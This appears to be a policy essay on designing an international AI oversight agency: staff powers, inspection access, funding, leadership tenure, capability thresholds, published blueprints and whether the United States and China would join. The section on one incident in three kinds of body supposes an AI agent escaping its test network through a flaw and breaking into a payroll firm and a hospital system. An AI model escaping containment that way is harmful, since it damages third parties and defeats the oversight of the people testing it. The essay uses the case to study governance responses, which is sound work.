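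The best precedent for letting staff choose what to investigate is North Korea in 1993, when Hans Blix, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, demanded a special inspection and forced the agency's board to take sides. But North Korea refused, and the agency didn't make such a demand again, even over Syria. Members would also lose some control over what embarrassing information about them came out, and a small staff could waste months on whatever was in the news. A limit of, say, five staff-initiated inquiries a year would reduce both problems. Letting staff propose agenda items would take much less control from members, who could still vote an item off the agenda but would have to do so openly.

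### Standing access to sites and models

Staff with standing access can enter data centres and test models without negotiating each visit. Iraq after 1991 is the best argument for standing access. Relying on it is risky, though, because a government can shut inspectors out whatever agreements it has signed, as Iran has shown since 2025.

Much of this access could be remote. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that inspectors from international organisations use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as inspectors whom one state sends to another. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes how remote monitoring might work for computing. An auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with a training run that its owner hasn't declared. The auditor learns whether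 the chip is in use, but not what it is computing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology, although some would need large investments in equipment.

The drawback of inspections is that inspectors can also spy. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, inspections offered both reassurance and opportunities for espionage in the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive verification. Governments negotiating over AI could likewise reach agreement by leaving out whatever staff would have to inspect.

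### Publishing without approval

An AI agency could give governments two days to read a finding and attach a reply, but no right to change it. Governments couldn't rewrite the reports of the ozone treaty's panels either, and several of the treaty's biggest changes followed those reports. At the IPCC, by contrast, a few governments got figures they disliked removed from a summary in 2014.

Governments can more easily disown a text they never approved, and developers may show staff less if they expect staff to publish what they see. Staff could reassure developers by publishing a conclusion without the method, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the weaknesses in cryptography. But outsiders couldn't check that conclusion, so staff should at least publish any disagreement among themselves. A published minority view would probably have done the chemical weapons organisation less harm than the leaks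 over Douma did.

### Research and testing in house

Staff who run their own tests can discover things that no government knows, as the nuclear agency did when it measured North Korea's plutonium. An AI agency could instead rely on other people's investigations, as the UN's scientific panel did with METR's work on the Hugging Face break-in. That is cheaper, and often enough to explain an incident that is already public.

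A better argument for an in-house laboratory is that tests go out of date. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the 1997 inspection rules for chemical weapons still largely hold, while AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. The tests will have to be rewritten repeatedly. Whoever rewrites them decides what companies have to show, and the companies will probably do it themselves if the staff can't.

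An international project for safety research could face problems beyond paying for salaries and computing. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) warns that such a project might struggle to get access to models, and that taking safety researchers away from the leading companies might not be worthwhile.

### A head who is hard to remove

A treaty could give the head a single seven-year term and allow dismissal only for misconduct, after an independent hearing. It could also require two-thirds of all members to vote for dismissal, rather than two-thirds of those voting. The United States got 48 votes to remove José Bustani in 2002, and would have needed 97 under that rule.

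Job security doesn't guarantee that a head will act boldly. Margaret Chan hesitated over Ebola even though she was in her last term. Members might also be stuck with an incompetent head for seven years. Governments that can't dismiss a head have more reason to fight over the appointment, and agreeing on one is already hard at the UN. A deputy could take over until members agreed, but the deputy's supporters would then have a reason to prolong the deadlock.

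### Compulsory dues

If members must pay dues under a fixed formula, they can't fund only the work they like. But a large payer can still withhold its share, as the United States threatened to do in 2002. If a member that pays 22 per cent of the budget stopped paying, reserves worth a quarter of the budget would cover the gap for just over a year. If no member paid more than 10 per cent, the same reserves would last two and a half years, but smaller countries would have to pay more from the start.

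Voluntary funding can give staff more freedom. The climate secretariat, for example, used foundation grants for work outside its mandate. Governments also tend to freeze a budget when an increase would make all of them pay more, as the nuclear agency's members did. Fees from AI companies would grow with the industry, and the European Medicines Agency already gets most of its income from drug company fees. But staff would then depend on the companies they inspect, so members would have to set the fee rate in advance.

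### Career staff and seconded staff

The UN first borrowed inspectors for Iraq from governments. They were skilled, but the arrangement also led to spying. The UN employees who replaced them were easier to trust but less likely to get intelligence. An AI agency would find it harder to choose between borrowing staff and hiring its own, because the people who know frontier models best work for companies or a few national institutes.

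Long careers help an agency keep its skills. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, a seven-year limit on service already causes a brain drain at the chemical weapons organisation. However, an official who left an AI company ten years ago may not understand its current models. The agency could have career staff hold the evidence and write the findings, while seconded staff design tests and stay away from cases involving their own country or employer. This would slow the work somewhat, since the person who knew a model best would often be excluded from the case.

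### Thresholds that oblige governments to meet

Members could agree that the board must meet within a week if staff find that a model has a particular dangerous ability. The leaders' statement of September 2026 points in this direction. Staff wouldn't have to persuade anyone that the subject deserved a meeting, and they might be bolder in their findings because a meeting is a small consequence. In the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, governments attached a much larger consequence to a staff finding, the end of most sanctions.

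But governments can meet and do nothing. The nuclear agency's board, for example, waited 15 months before sending its 2025 finding on Iran to the Security Council.

The threshold also has to be measurable. Suppose a model crosses it by breaking into a practice network in at least 5 of 100 attempts. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time on average would cross it in about 56 per cent of tests, so two honest laboratories testing the same model could easily disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

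Members should set the numerical threshold and leave staff to measure. In 1963 the American and Soviet governments disagreed about how many inspections a nuclear test ban needed, and according to War on the Rocks, neither figure came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. A threshold for AI would require the same sort of judgement.

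### Findings that stand unless members overturn them

Normally a staff recommendation has no effect until enough governments vote for it, but members could agree that recommendations take effect unless enough governments vote against them. Suppose an agency has 40 members, and its staff recommend that companies suspend a type of test. Twelve governments vote for the recommendation, 15 vote against it and 13 abstain. The recommendation would fail under the normal rule, but it would take effect if 27 votes were needed to reject it.

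The World Trade Organization shows both the strength and the drawback of this rule. Since 1995, rulings in trade disputes have taken effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them, and members have never rejected one. The United States came to resent the rulings and blocked the appointment of new judges, and by December 2019 the appeals body had too few to hear a case. Officials may also weaken a finding to avoid a clash with governments. The European Commission can propose fines for governments with excessive deficits, which stand unless a large majority of governments object, but in 2016 it proposed fines of zero for Spain and Portugal.

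A deadline can weaken evaluators by letting a developer release a model before they finish testing it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found this in an American proposal for mandatory testing before release. The government's evaluators couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it if they missed the deadline. If the evaluators were understaffed, models would therefore be released without complete testing.

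### Features that need each other

Several of these features have little effect on their own. If staff have access but can't publish, the board may keep quiet about a danger they find. Staff who can publish but lack access can mostly only repeat what companies and outside investigators have disclosed, which is roughly the position of the UN's panel. The voting rule on challenge inspections strongly favoured inspecting, but it never mattered because staff couldn't start an inspection.

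The staff's weakest power can severely limit their influence, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose staff can change an outcome only if they hear of a danger in time, prove it, tell every government and get the board to meet. If they have an 80 per cent chance at each step, they succeed 41 per cent of the time. If their chance of hearing in time drops to 10 per cent, they succeed 5 per cent of the time, and even if the other three steps were certain, they would succeed only 10 per cent of the time. Governments could therefore grant staff many powers and still leave them with little influence by withholding early access.

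Compulsory dues, career contracts and a head who is hard to remove mainly help staff use their powers under pressure. There is little point in adopting these protections in an agency whose staff have no powers that anyone would want to attack.

### What the published blueprints give the staff

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorts them into seven models by function, from building scientific consensus to enforcing restrictions. It leaves open whether members should vote by consensus or majority and how an agency should update its mandate as AI changes, both of which would greatly affect the staff.

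Ho and colleagues, who included researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, described four possible bodies. One resembles the IPCC. Another would set standards, help countries apply them and "possibly" monitor compliance. Its staff would have far more influence if it did the monitoring. Robert Trager, a co-author, also helped to design an organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. Members could refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries.

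Belfield would give an International AI Agency a similar role. Only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import advanced chips, and it would later try out audits and inspections of data centres. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) proposes a milder role that would not include licensing every model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) goes much further and proposes a power to pause the development of models above a computing threshold.

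| Blueprint | What the body would do | Where its force would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues: scientific commission | Establish a scientific position on AI's opportunities and risks | Governments' trust in the science |
| Ho and colleagues: governance organisation | Set standards, help apply them and possibly monitor compliance | Mostly from monitoring, if members allow it |
| Trager and others: certification | Certify countries that meet international standards | Members' bans on imports from uncertified countries |
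| Belfield | Check national regulation, and later inspect data centres | Uncertified countries can't import advanced chips |
| Chesterman and Hall | Support common tests and incident reporting, and help governments regulate | Shared evidence and the members' own laws |
| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Audit models, information security and company governance | National institutes can pause development |
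| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Monitor electricity, chip exports and cloud use, and inspect sites | Unusual readings trigger an inspection automatically |

The certification plans look strongest on paper, because a staff judgement could cut off a country's imports. Those high stakes are also a weakness, because in the UN decisions that Ege and colleagues studied, staff had less influence when a decision mattered a lot to members, and few decisions would matter more than one about certification. Belfield's penalty would also do little to the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips.

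*International Agreements on AI Safety* would give the power to pause development to a network of national institutes, so national officials would have most of the influence. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. The staff's influence would depend largely on who employs the auditors. If the auditors work for private firms or national governments, an international secretariat might do little more than collect their reports.

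### One incident in three kinds of body

Suppose a company is testing an AI agent on hacking tasks. On day 1 the agent escapes from the test network through an unknown flaw in the testing software and enters the servers of a payroll firm in another country. It also gets into a hospital's booking system, but nobody notices. Three other developers use the same testing software.

An assessment secretariat would serve a panel of outside scientists who review published evidence. A coordinator would link national institutes, each of which decides what to share. The inspectorate in this example has all the features above, and its 40 member countries have passed laws requiring companies to report serious incidents to it within three days. The developer and both victims are in those countries.

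| Day | Assessment secretariat | Coordinator of national institutes | Inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: the developer notices the payroll breach and tells its government | Knows nothing | Knows nothing | Receives the developer's report and orders it to keep its logs |
| 5 | Knows nothing | Hears from the developer's national institute, if that government agrees, and alerts the others in confidence | Opens an inquiry and starts reading the logs |
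| 7 | Knows nothing | Arranges a call between institutes | Finds the hospital breach and the flaw. Warns the hospital, the software's maker and the other developers |
| 10 | Knows nothing | Waits for the developer's national institute to finish its own work | Repeats the escape in its laboratory and finds that the agent has crossed a threshold. Publishes a short finding without the method |
| 12: the payroll firm announces the breach | Learns of it from the news and asks the panel's chairs whether they want a brief | Confirms that the institutes are in contact | Answers governments' questions |
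| 17 | Collects public statements for the scientists | Proposes a joint test of similar agents | The board has to meet. Staff recommend suspending such tests until companies fix the flaw, which stands unless 27 members reject it |
| 75 | The panel publishes a brief | Publishes the results of the joint test, if every institute agrees | Publishes a full report |

The inspectorate does the most, but its influence depends on what would have happened without it. The developer might have found the hospital breach a few days later, and its government might have warned the other companies. If another company was due to run a similar test on day 9, the inspectorate's warning on day 7 could have prevented a second break-in.

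The coordinator could have passed on much the same warning by day 7 if the developer's government had told it about the flaw. So a coordinator may be nearly as useful as an inspectorate when that government is willing to share information, but much less useful when it isn't. The coordinator also needs a competent institute to contact. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, China still has no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier risks, and the American process is voluntary and incomplete.

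The assessment comes much too late to affect the incident. Its brief could still affect the laws governments pass a year later, although the scientists would have most of that influence.

If the developer's country isn't a member, the inspectorate doesn't learn of the breach on day 3. It finds out when the payroll firm does, perhaps on day 12. Staff can then examine the payroll firm's records, but they can't order the developer to hand over its logs, and they may never learn about the hospital. They would still have more information than the assessment secretariat would. Their position resembles that of WHO staff in 2003, who learned about SARS from patients outside China.

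### Unelected power, capture and error

The inspectorate's staff could hold up a product that millions of people want, and no voter chose them. Their defenders can reply that governments would set the thresholds and could overturn any finding. This is a good answer for publication and obligatory meetings, which don't stop anyone from acting, but a weaker one for findings that stand by default. If 27 of 40 members have to reject a finding, 14 governments can keep it in force against the other 26, and those 14 might represent a small share of the world's people. A suspension that lapsed after 30 days unless a majority renewed it would give staff time to act without letting a minority prolong it.

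Companies could capture the staff by hiring them later at several times the pay, since an inspector who hopes for such a job has a reason to be lenient. A two-year ban on joining an inspected company would help, but it would also put off good recruits. States could capture the staff by lending officials to the agency or choosing a compliant head. Weakening the staff wouldn't protect the agency from this influence, because an agency with no evidence of its own depends on what companies and governments tell it.

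Staff will also make mistakes, and more of them than the quality of their tests suggests. Suppose they test 40 models a year, of which two are dangerous, and their test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models but wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones. They will then flag an average of 1.8 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones a year, so about half their alarms will be false. If another team has to confirm each alarm with an equally good test, and the two tests don't share blind spots, false alarms fall to about one every ten years, while staff still catch 1.6 dangerous models a year. One positive test should therefore be enough to call a meeting, but staff should need a confirmed result before a finding can stand by default.

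### Would the United States and China join?

Suppose serious incidents are distributed like AI computing power, with about three-quarters in the United States and 15 per cent in China. Suppose also that a strong agency changes the outcome in half the incidents it covers, and a weak one in 5 per cent. If both countries stay out of the strong agency, it covers a tenth of all incidents and changes the outcome in 5 per cent of the total, the same share as a weak agency that every country joins. If China joins but the United States doesn't, the strong agency's share rises to 12.5 per cent.

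These figures are invented, and they slightly underrate the strong agency, because its staff could still investigate breaches from the victims' side. But they show why governments disagree about where to start. Chesterman and Hall, who both served on the UN advisory body on AI, would begin with a coalition of willing states. They think the United States and China will be indispensable in the long run but shouldn't hold up the process now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead proposes starting with a coalition led by those two countries that would limit the scale of training and verify the limits by tracking chips. A cap on training would be pointless without them, whereas common tests and incident reports would be useful to any group of countries.

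Strong staff might also be a reason to join. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Whether staff could help depends on how each government sees the race. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, both racing at 1, and holding back alone at 0. It should then hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same, and inspectors could raise its confidence above that level. But if it values racing alone at 4, it does better by racing, whatever the other does. Inspectors would then help only if cheating led to a penalty.

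Even if both governments wanted verification, they might prefer to do it themselves. In the treaties Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined, bilateral agreements relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. For thirteen years, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses verification based on proofs and infrastructure as well as on oversight. If technical proofs became good enough, each country could show it was keeping a promise without admitting many foreign inspectors. International staff would then have little to do in the two countries that matter most.

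A treaty with two levels of membership could avoid a choice between a strong agency and one that includes the United States and China. All members would report incidents and let staff publish, and each could choose whether to accept inspections as well, much as countries choose whether to adopt the nuclear agency's Additional Protocol. The United States and China would probably pick the lower level, but staff would at least hear about some American and Chinese incidents, which a strong agency without those countries might miss.

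Governments may not have long to decide. Brookings reports that China wants to build alternative institutions for AI governance, and the United States already has early access to new models under its own arrangements. If a coalition spent five years building a respected inspectorate, the two countries might no longer need it.
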